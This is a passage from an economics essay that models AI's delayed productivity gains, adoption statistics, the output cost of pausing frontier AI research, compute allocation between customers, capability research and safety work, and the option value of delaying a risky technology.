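| 4 | 97.2 | 4 | 101.2 | +0.4% |
| 5 | 97.6 | 4 | 101.6 | +0.4% |
| 6 | 102.0 | 0 | 102.0 | +4.5% |

A statistician who counts only workers and goods records a 4% fall in productivity in the first year, although the workers produced as much as before if their redesign work is included. In the sixth year, measured productivity jumps 4.5%, although total production rose by only 0.4%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level in a rough J shape. The 2% gain that remains is the return on 20 units of earlier investment. Accounts that counted the redesign as capital would show no growth in total factor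 productivity.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the error. Let *y*, *n*, *k* and *i* be the growth rates of measured output, labour, capital and investment. Labour earns a share *w* of measured output. Measured investment is a share *x* of measured output, and each dollar of it comes with *m* dollars of assets that nobody records. The usual method gives capital the rest of the income and treats any growth that labour and capital cannot explain as productivity growth:

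measured productivity growth = *y* − *wn* − (1 − *w*)*k*

Two corrections are needed. Firms also produced unrecorded assets worth *mx* of measured output, so growth in these adds *mxi* to the growth of output. Somebody also earned the income from producing them. Wages are already on record in full, so the missing income belongs to capital, and capital's share rises by *mx*:

true productivity growth = *y* + *mxi* − *wn* − (1 − *w* + *mx*)*k*

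Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

true growth − measured growth = *mx*(*i* − *k*)

Official figures for productivity growth are therefore too low while investment grows faster than the capital stock, and too high once it grows more slowly. In an example where investment is 2% of output and each dollar of it comes with three dollars of unrecorded investment, the official figure is 1.2 percentage points too low if investment grows by 30% a year and capital by 10%. If investment later stops growing while capital still grows by 10%, the figure is 0.6 points too high. When both grow at the same rate, there is no error, however large the unrecorded investment is.

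*m* is hard to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices, assuming that investors recognize the value of assets that accountants leave out. Among American listed companies, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and a dollar of accumulated research spending with about $1.90 to $3, depending on the statistical method. Using such multipliers, they calculate that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. Official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. The gap was still widening in 2017, so the later phase, in which official figures overstate growth, had not yet begun.

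The estimated effect was much smaller for AI. American output grew about 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Companies' recorded AI investment was $26–39 billion in 2016, so AI could account for the whole shortfall only if each recorded dollar came with roughly $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find this plausible for 2017, since earlier work on computers found even higher ratios, but they concede that AI investment before then was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

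Share prices are a questionable measure of intangible capital. A company's market value can exceed the value of its recorded assets because it has redesigned its work, but also because it faces little competition or because investors are too optimistic. If investors have overestimated AI, this method overstates the capital. It can estimate how large the lag would be if the lag explanation is right, but it is weak evidence for that explanation.

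### How far AI has spread

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the official data. The bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), put the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May, so adoption seems to have sped up over the summer. During those earlier months, 20–23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, which turned out to be about right or slightly low.

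Older figures are not comparable with newer ones because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and by that measure Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The new question covers any business function, so it also counts uses such as customer service and accounting (Federal Reserve, 2026). A chart that joins the two series jumps by about seven points, largely because of the new wording.

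Counting firms also understates how much of the economy AI has reached. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. In the October data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Adoption appears to be lower in Canada, at about 12% of businesses, according to Wyonch.

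Many firms use AI without having reorganised around it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical, because they sought out business training. If even they are mostly still trying out tools, other small firms have probably done less co-invention.

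*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their companies. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Executives who used AI regularly averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The survey records what managers have noticed, and few managers could notice a gain of half a percent amid ordinary changes in sales. It also averages firms that adopted AI years ago with firms that have just started.

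Official statistics have not shown a clear gain either. Wyonch reports that the spread of AI has not coincided with faster productivity growth across the G7 economies. That conclusion relies on studies from 2024, before much of the adoption described above, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of productivity gains, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them productively. Wyonch cites estimates that AI contributed roughly one percentage point to American growth in 2025. Most of the measurable effect came from capital spending, and imports of foreign chips offset some of it. Total factor productivity is a better guide because it subtracts the contribution of the extra capital.

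### Faster tasks and total output

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews many experiments on individual tasks and finds that workers are often much faster with AI. How much each experiment shows about output depends on what the researchers measured.

Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took about 40% less time, and its writing was about 18% better. Random assignment makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the difference, but the researchers set the tasks and did not observe what participants would have done with the time they saved.

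Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support staff at a large company resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. Resolving issues is the service the company provides, so this is close to a measure of output. However, the study covers only one company and one kind of work. Customers also don't have more problems just because staff solve them faster, so the company may provide the same amount of support at a lower cost.

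Software studies measure something further from the final product. In a controlled experiment, programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues ran three workplace experiments with nearly 5,000 developers and found that those with AI completed 26% more tasks a week. After a programming task is completed, the company still has to review and test the code, decide whether to release it, and find customers who want it.

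If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a program, cutting coding time by 55.8% shortens the total by about 17%, which would allow 20% more releases if everyone else could keep up. But if code reviewers are already fully occupied, the company releases no more than before, and unreviewed code piles up. To measure the gain in output, researchers would have to track code, releases, and sales or use at the same companies.

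People do some tasks worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4 and found that they did better on tasks the model could handle but worse on tasks just beyond its ability, because they trusted wrong answers that sounded plausible. A company that uses AI for everything therefore gets an average of gains and losses, which an experiment on a well-chosen task does not measure.

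### Three readings of the weak totals

AI has brought large gains on individual tasks but little change in measured national productivity. The explanation could be a lag, a small overall effect, or real gains that the statistics miss. If the lag is long, much of the benefit of existing models is still to come, which matters to the debate about pausing.

The argument that AI will raise productivity only slightly is mainly arithmetic. If AI saves 15% on tasks that account for 5% of the economy's costs, the result is a one-time productivity gain of about 0.75%. Economists who make this argument, such as Daron Acemoglu, doubt that AI will soon do well on the many tasks that need judgement and have no easily checked answer. The calculation leaves out new products and reorganised industries, which produced most of the gain from electricity, so it is strongest as a forecast for the next few years.

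Some gains would never appear in the accounts. If a law firm uses AI to write better contracts at the same price, its revenue does not change, and national statistics record little or nothing. The J-curve's error reverses when unrecorded investment starts to produce goods for sale, but an uncounted improvement in quality may stay uncounted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Syverson's finding that uncounted benefits of digital products were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown that began before AI spread. The same may not hold for AI, because it changes the quality of many services that statisticians already find hard to measure.

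All three can be partly true, and in the early years they are hard to tell apart. If the four workers in the earlier example had spent their time on a useless redesign, output in the fifth year would have been 96 instead of 97.6. A national statistician could easily mistake a difference that small for an ordinary fluctuation. In the sixth year, output would have been 100 instead of 102.

Researchers could get an earlier answer from data on individual firms. They would need to know when each firm adopted AI, how many hours its staff spent on training and redesign, and what it produced afterwards. If the lag explanation is right, gains should keep growing for years after adoption, especially at firms that spent the most time on redesign. If AI's effect is small, gains should level off early. Comparing users with non-users would mislead, because Yotzov and colleagues find that firms that are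 already more productive are more likely to use AI. A much fairer test would be to compare offices within a company that introduced AI one office at a time, in random order.

Researchers could look for unmeasured gains by tracking results that do not depend on prices, such as contract errors, patient recovery or faults in released software. If these improved at firms using AI while revenue stayed flat, mismeasurement would be the better explanation. If neither these results nor revenue had improved several years after a firm reorganised, the lag explanation would be less plausible.

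The pattern of productivity growth across industries would also help show whether AI is comparable to electricity. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's comparison of growth that rises everywhere at once to yeast, and growth in scattered places to mushrooms. American manufacturing in the 1920s seemed to follow the yeast pattern. If AI raises productivity only in programming and customer support, it will look more like a useful tool for those jobs than a new electricity.

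Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, though almost none of them noticed a gain in the last three. If they still report no gain in 2029, the comparison with electricity will be harder to defend.

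## What a pause would cost in adoption and output

If much of AI's effect on productivity is still to come, a pause in frontier research could delay part of it. The cost of that delay is the present value of the output and other benefits people lose by waiting. It rises with the length of the pause and with how fast AI would otherwise have raised output. It also depends on how long the pause delays gains for users, since a year without new models need not set a hospital or law firm back by a year.

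### A formula for the cost of delay

Let *a* be the percentage by which AI raises a country's output in a given year, compared with the same economy without AI. If a pause pushes the whole path of *a* back by *D* years, each year gets the contribution that would otherwise have come *D* years earlier. The country then loses roughly *D* times that year's rise in *a*. Over all future years *t*, the total is

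cost ≈ *p* × *D* × sum of [(rise in *a* in year *t*) / (1 + *r* − *g*)^*t*]

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of output. The formula subtracts *g* from *r* because the same percentage loss is larger in absolute terms when the economy is bigger. The pass-through, *p*, is the share of the delay that reaches users. The result is a percentage of current annual output.

If AI adds 0.5% of output a year for twenty years, output ends up 10% higher. A one-year pause would delay each of those gains by a year, so output would be 0.5% lower than it otherwise would have been in each of the first twenty years, then catch up in the twenty-first. With a discount rate two percentage points above the growth rate, those losses are worth about 8% of one year's output. In an economy of $30 trillion, a little smaller than the American one, that is about $2.5 trillion. If the pause delays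 the gains to users by only three months, the cost is about 2%, or $600 billion.

The discount rate matters less here than it does for harms in the distant future. The cost is 9% if the rate is one point above growth and just under 7% if it is four points above. How long AI keeps adding to output matters more. If the yearly rises of 0.5% never stopped, the paused economy would never catch up, and the cost would be 25%. Laboratories might also make up lost time, as Anthropic expects to do in part through smaller-scale research during its own delay. If they recovered half of a one-year delay after two years, the cost would fall from 8% to below 5%.

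The formula overstates the loss in one respect, because it includes the extra output without subtracting the cost of producing it. A pause would also postpone spending on chips and training runs. Forecasts of total factor productivity account for the extra capital, so they are closer than GDP forecasts to what people would lose.

Output, however, leaves out much of what people get from free tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, up from $112 billion the year before. The increase equals about 0.2% of American output. Some of the increase would probably have happened with the older models, as people found more uses for them.

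### Forecasts put through the formula

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise world output by 7%, or $7 trillion, over ten years. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, compares this with McKinsey's larger estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, and with the work of Daron Acemoglu, who thought such numbers were far too high.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He also forecast that GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* American output has grown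 by about 3% a year since 1947, so a decade of AI would add about as much output as four to six months of ordinary growth.

Forecasts from 2025 are mostly higher. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade for countries such as the United States and Britain. The 2026 forecast is from a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives expect a gain of 1.4% over three years.

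The table shows the cost of a one-year delay, as a percentage of one year's output, with the discount rate two points above growth.

| Forecast | Gain from AI | Whole delay reaches users | Quarter of the delay reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% over 10 years | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Acemoglu, productivity, 2024 | 0.66% over 10 years | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Acemoglu, GDP, 2024 | 1.1–1.6% over 10 years | 1.0–1.4% | 0.2–0.4% |
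| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% over 10 years | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year for 10 years | 3.6–11.7% | 0.9–2.9% |
| Executives, 2026 | 1.4% over 3 years | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The executives' row covers only three years. If the gains they expect continued at the same rate for ten years, a full year's delay would cost about 4%.

These forecasts differ mainly over how many tasks AI will change and how much it will save on each. The two estimates are multiplied together, so small differences in each compound. Doubling both of Acemoglu's estimates would quadruple his forecast from 0.66% to 2.6%.

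Forecasters also assume different levels of AI capability. Acemoglu relied on estimates of what language models could do at about the time he wrote, so most of the gain he forecasts would arrive even if no laboratory ever trained a better model. Forecasters who expect far larger gains usually expect them from models that do not exist yet, and a one-year pause would delay those models by a year. A pass-through of a quarter is therefore probably too high for the small forecasts and too low for the large ones, so the disagreement about what a pause would cost is wider than it looks in the table.

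### Explosive growth

A few economists think AI could speed up growth about tenfold. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100, though they warn against confidence in that figure. They also cite Tom Davidson, who put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed, and an older model by Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%.

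If AI systems could do people's work, an economy could expand its workforce through investment, which it can't do with human workers. The added systems would produce more output, which would pay for more systems. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth can exceed 30% a year without any new inventions if building an AI worker is cheap enough. To grow that fast, the economy would have to invest about 20% of its output if a system that does one person's work costs $15,000, a figure they get from chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Many rich countries have invested that much. At $50,000 it would have to invest about 46%, which very few have managed.

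New inventions would add to this. If AI can do both research and production, more output pays for more researchers and machines. Ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. That is still enough for growth to accelerate if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68%.

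The main economic objection is that some work may resist automation. If people still had to do a fifth of all the work, and nothing could substitute for it, moving everyone into that fifth would raise output at most fivefold. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in about six years. Land, energy and regulation could limit growth sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who cite these limits seldom say how much growth would still be possible. This criticism is fair, but it neither measures the limits nor shows that they leave room for rapid growth.

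The formula needs a small change here because its approximation is inaccurate for such large yearly rises. Suppose growth is about to jump from 2% to 30% for ten years, and a one-year pause adds another year at 2% first. Output is then about 22% lower in each of the ten years than it would have been without the pause. If the discount rate stays two points above growth, as the Ramsey formula gives with ρ at 2% and η at 1, the total discounted loss is about twice a year's output. If the discount rate stayed at 4%, which would treat an extra dollar as worth nearly as much to people who had become many times richer, the loss would be about nine times a year's output.

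Even a small chance of explosive growth therefore outweighs the ordinary forecasts. A 10% chance that a pause would delay such a boom by a full year would add about 20% of a year's output to the expected cost, several times more than most rows of the table. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds cover the rest of the century, so they don't establish how likely a pause in the next few years is to cause such a delay.

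### The argument from unused capability

Many people who watch how businesses use AI expect a frontier pause to cost those businesses very little. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models and won't stop adopting AI just because no newer model is available. Her premises are that most firms use little of what existing models can do, that co-invention holds them back more than model quality does, and that a pause leaves deployed models in place.

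*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case that AI will spread slowly. It separates four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start to use the products, and finally organisations adapt their work, rules and habits around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which has little to do with how quickly researchers improve the technology.

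One reason they give for the slow middle stages is that a capable model can still be an unreliable product. They cite a tool that Epic, a supplier of hospital software, made to warn doctors of sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave staff many false alarms.

A firm that is five years behind what existing models can do can keep adopting unused capabilities during a one-year pause. Its lag shrinks to four years, and its adoption is not delayed. A pause delays adoption only once the firm catches up with the frontier. A firm already at the frontier has no unused capabilities to adopt, so a one-year pause delays its adoption by close to a year.

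Narayanan and Kapoor make some of the best arguments that a pause in research would be cheap, but they see little need for governments to impose one. They think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for example by increasing inequality.

Their forecast of decades has critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This matters because the costs of a pause may not appear until after it ends. If users would have caught up with the frontier in 2032, a one-year pause in 2027 could cost nothing for five years and a good deal afterwards.

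### Who uses the newest models

Most firms use little of the AI available to them. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks its customers' spending on AI, and its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) finds that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as their other spending does. If agents were doing much work without people, more of that use would happen at weekends.

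OpenAI and Anthropic get 80% of their business revenue from 1% of businesses. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, about 625 times as much as the median firm. Most of these heavy users are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Their lead over other firms seems to be growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as much text per user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January.

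Averaging over firms therefore understates the pass-through. A software company that spends thousands of dollars a month on AI for each engineer is probably much closer to using up what current models can do than a dentist's office that pays for a few subscriptions. If AI's contribution to output follows spending, most of it comes from firms like the software company. But spending is a poor measure of benefit, and Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September, more than twice the share of firms that tell the Census Bureau they use it.

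Even heavy users have been moving some work to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models accounted for 45% of the tokens (words or parts of words) that businesses bought, down from a peak of 53% in August. Some companies told Ramp they now default to a cheaper model because it does the job well enough. Software engineering still accounts for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Ramp expects support teams to rely on fast, cheap models.

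A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that a pause affects only work that now runs on frontier models and that every token is worth the same. The pass-through would then be 45%, and the cost in the example of 0.5% a year would be 3.7% instead of 2%. Frontier tokens cost more, so the work they do is probably worth more, which would raise the figure. Cheaper models could do some of that work just as well, which would lower it. A longer pause would increasingly affect work on cheaper models too, because laboratories use their best models to help train them.

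### How far better models help adoption

Co-invention and model quality each make the other more valuable, which the premise that co-invention matters more leaves out. In the example of the laboratory, the hospitals and law firms did less co-invention when the model stopped improving.

Reliability is the clearest example of how a pause could slow adoption. Suppose an agent has to get twenty steps right to process an insurance claim. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it finishes about 36% of claims without a mistake, and the insurer has to check everything. At 99%, it finishes 82%. The insurer could redesign its office around the second agent but hardly around the first. During a pause, better software around the model can close part of this gap, for example by having a second model check each step, but a better model would close it for every insurer at once. Narayanan and Kapoor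 cite unreliable products to explain why diffusion is slow, which also implies that halting improvements in reliability could slow it further.

Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* found that the share of its customers paying for AI rose quickly in 2025, when models improved a lot, and then stayed at 45% in November as the effect faded. The timing suggests that model quality matters to adoption, because organisations don't suddenly get better at co-invention and then stop. This is only one episode, though, and it measures whether firms pay for AI, which is the easiest part of adoption. By September 2026 the share had risen another eleven percentage points, but Ramp now thinks that growth will have to come from existing customers using AI more intensively.

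Practical use also influences research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes progress, in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, as a loop between the two. If they are right, firms that kept working with existing models during a pause would find out where those models fail, and laboratories could use that knowledge to recover part of the lost time when they started again.

### Waiting for the next model

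A pause would leave deployed models in place but change what firms expect of future ones. Nathan Rosenberg pointed out in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that a firm may sensibly put off buying a new technology if it expects a much better version soon. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption, so a pause might speed it up.

Suppose a firm plans five years ahead and can spend 100 to redesign its work around an AI model. A redesign around today's model would earn 40 a year, and one around a better model due in a year would earn 60 a year. Redesigning now earns 200 in total, for a profit of 100. Waiting a year earns 240, for a profit of 140, so the firm waits. If a one-year pause delays the better model until two years from now, waiting earns only 180, for a profit of 80, so the firm redesigns immediately.

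The firm adopts sooner under the pause, but its profit falls from 140 to 100. The pause would produce a net gain only if the earlier redesign were worth more than 40 to other people, such as competitors who copy it. That could happen, because users of a general purpose technology gain from one another's adoption. A net gain is most likely when a better model is always a year away and many firms are waiting.

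The effect of a pause depends heavily on whether a firm can keep its redesign when it changes models. A firm that buys access to an AI model can often upgrade in an afternoon, unlike a factory owner who bought a motor in 1905, and Ramp reports that companies find switching increasingly easy. If the redesign in the example carried over to the better model, a firm that started now would earn 40 in the first year and 60 in each of the next four, for a profit of 180. It would have no reason to wait, and a one-year pause would cost it 20. Rosenberg's effect should be strongest for spending tied to the weaknesses of a particular model, such as an elaborate system for catching its mistakes.

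Expectations can also make a pause more expensive, because firms may drop investments that depend on the next model. Suppose a redesign takes a year, costs 100, is useless with today's model and will earn 30 a year with the next one. If that model arrives in a year, the firm gets four years of use and makes 20. With a one-year pause, it would get three years of use and lose 10, so it drops the project. Customers and suppliers who would have benefited also lose out.

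It is hard to tell which kind of firm is more common. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect gains over the next three years that almost none of them have seen yet, so some are probably investing ahead of results. But they may expect those gains to come from their own co-invention rather than from better models. The pauses of 2026 are little help in settling the question, because most lasted days or weeks, too short to change a five-year plan. Firms would also have less reason to stop waiting during a pause with no announced end than during one with a fixed date.

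### The computing power that a pause frees

A research pause would free a great deal of computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, while Anthropic spent about 60% in 2025. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's options, laboratories would have to use all of that compute to serve customers.

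The value of the extra compute depends on what customers could do with it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so four times the compute is worth twice as much. On that assumption, raising customers' share of a laboratory's compute from 45% to 95% would make the services about 45% more valuable. If existing AI adds 1% to output, and that contribution grows in proportion to the value of the services, the shift would add another 0.45% to output during a one-year pause. That would offset between a fifth and a quarter of the 2% cost in the earlier example.

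Recent prices suggest a smaller offset. Ramp found that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. Customers bought more tokens, but their total spending hardly grew in August and September. Gan cites estimates that a 10% fall in price increases purchases by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so each additional token is worth a good deal less than the last. Unused capability also suggests a smaller offset, because a firm that barely uses the models it has will not do much with more compute. The gain would go mostly to the heavy users who already want more than the laboratories can supply.

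A pause in data-centre construction would have the opposite effect on users. Writing in Mint, Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, welcomes American politicians' calls for one. He complains that his own bank still has no reliable chatbot, and expects scarcer compute to make investors limit spending on model development. It would also make AI more expensive to use, which he sees as an advantage because companies would have time to redesign jobs before replacing people. Because this kind of pause directly raises the price users pay, its pass-through would be higher than that of a research pause.

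### Taking compute from customers or from research

Many proposals for a slowdown would use the freed compute for safety research rather than for serving customers. Gan asks where compute for safety should come from. His model covers the takeoff period, the months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts. In it, a single laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator minimizes the risk of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

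Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but does not delay any advances. Taking it from capability research lets customers keep their share, but they get better models later and the takeoff period ends later. The later end delays the point when capability research stops and its compute becomes available for other uses. Gan assumes that halving research compute slows research by only about 30%, and total compute keeps growing, so the halving would lengthen an 18-month takeoff period by only 4.1 months.

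Moving a unit of compute to safety work adds the same amount of safety research whether the unit comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows capability growth, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but keeps the world at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra research time outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

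Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on how much compute customers would get after the takeoff period. In Gan's units, taking it from customers causes a loss of 39. Taking it from capability research causes a loss of 66 if customers would later receive all the compute that research no longer needs, because each month of delay then deprives them of a large increase. The loss is only 37 if they could use none of it, for example because the laboratory had built its data centres for training. After allowing for the extra 25%, capability research is the source with the smaller loss if customers would hold less than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period, and customers are if they would hold more. Gan's two main cases put that share at 45% and 95%.

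If a pause gives customers the freed compute immediately, it costs less when they can do more with that compute. In Gan's model, customers must wait for the compute until the takeoff period ends, so slowing research costs more when they could do more with it.

Gan also finds that safety research should come early. If the extra compute for it is taken from customers, the best plan he tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5% once AI capability has made half of its gains for the period. Because research speeds up as models improve, that happens about 15 months into the 18-month period. Starting early helps because safety knowledge gained then protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose least while models are still relatively weak.

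The 63.5% threshold is sensitive to unsettled assumptions. If the value of services flattens out faster than the square root, as the short-run price estimates imply, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use. The same is true if the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, because they then have so little compute left that taking more does serious harm. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the split, and represents rivals only by the time limit.

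The result also depends on how the laboratory already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than 64%, cutting it causes so little delay that it is the cheaper source of compute in every case. Anthropic's share prospectus implies that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Capability research may therefore exceed 64%, but the remainder also covers free users, safety work and Anthropic's own use of its models. If those uses take more than about nine percentage points, capability research is below 64%, and the answer again depends on what customers could do with the compute.

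## Learning about harms by waiting or by using

Delaying a technology may be worthwhile, depending on whether people would find out during the delay if it is dangerous and whether they could undo a mistake.

Suppose a country can install a new AI tool everywhere. The tool has an 80% chance of earning 1 a year for ten years and a 20% chance of losing 3 a year over the same period. If nobody can remove the tool once it is installed, installing it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than never having it. But if the country will learn within a year whether the tool is good, even without installing it, it can wait, install the tool only if it is good, and expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The extra 5.2 is the option value of waiting, which comes from keeping the chance to refuse a bad tool.

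If the country could remove a bad tool after a year, installing it now would be worth 7.4, slightly more than waiting. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would be worth only 1.8, because the country would face the same gamble with nine years left instead of ten. Economists who model AI regulation disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a bad tool can be removed and whether anyone learns about its harms during the wait.

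### A disaster that may never come

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies option value to a general purpose technology. In the model, each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Their examples include disinformation that weakens democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production. A disaster can happen no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology, but it damages only the sectors that use it. Some of those can switch back to the old technology, and the rest are stuck. For example, secondary schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that students learn less.

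Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose people put the chance at 20% and think that a disaster, if one is coming, has a hazard rate of 10% a year. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 contain a disaster, and in about 13 of those it strikes within ten years. If nothing has happened by then, about 7 of the remaining 87 futures still contain one, so the chance has fallen to about 8%.

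A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds this year's expected loss from getting stuck:

α*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(*r* − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*N*/(*r* − *g*ₙ)]

*O* and *N* are the quality of the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates, and *r* is the discount rate. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it does after a disaster, per unit of quality. μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the disaster's hazard rate, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. (This is not the η in the Ramsey formula.) The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance this year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, and the bracket is what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output for good plus any damage beyond the new technology's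 output.

With α = 1, δ = 1.5, *O* = 1, *N* = 1.2, *r* = 5%, *g*ₒ = 1%, λ = 10% and η = 0.5, the gain from adopting is 0.2 a year. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the present value is 1/0.04 = 25 for the old technology's future output and 0.6/0.02 = 30 for the net damage, so the total loss from getting stuck is 55. If society puts the probability of disaster at 20%, the chance of getting stuck this year is 1% and the expected loss is 0.55, so society waits. At 5%, the expected loss is about 0.14, so society adopts. The gain and the expected loss are equal at a probability of about 7.3%.

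If the new technology instead improves by 4% a year, the net damage is worth 0.6/0.01 = 60, getting stuck costs 85, and the expected loss at a 5% belief is 0.21. Society waits at 5% too, even though faster growth seems like a better reason to adopt. The margin is narrow, and society would adopt after about three months as the belief falls and the new technology pulls ahead. The difference is larger if the belief starts at 20%, with society adopting after about six years at 3% growth and nearly eight at 4%.

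Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. Damage rises with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a bad outcome worse. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's value into the distant future, and a short delay loses little of that value.

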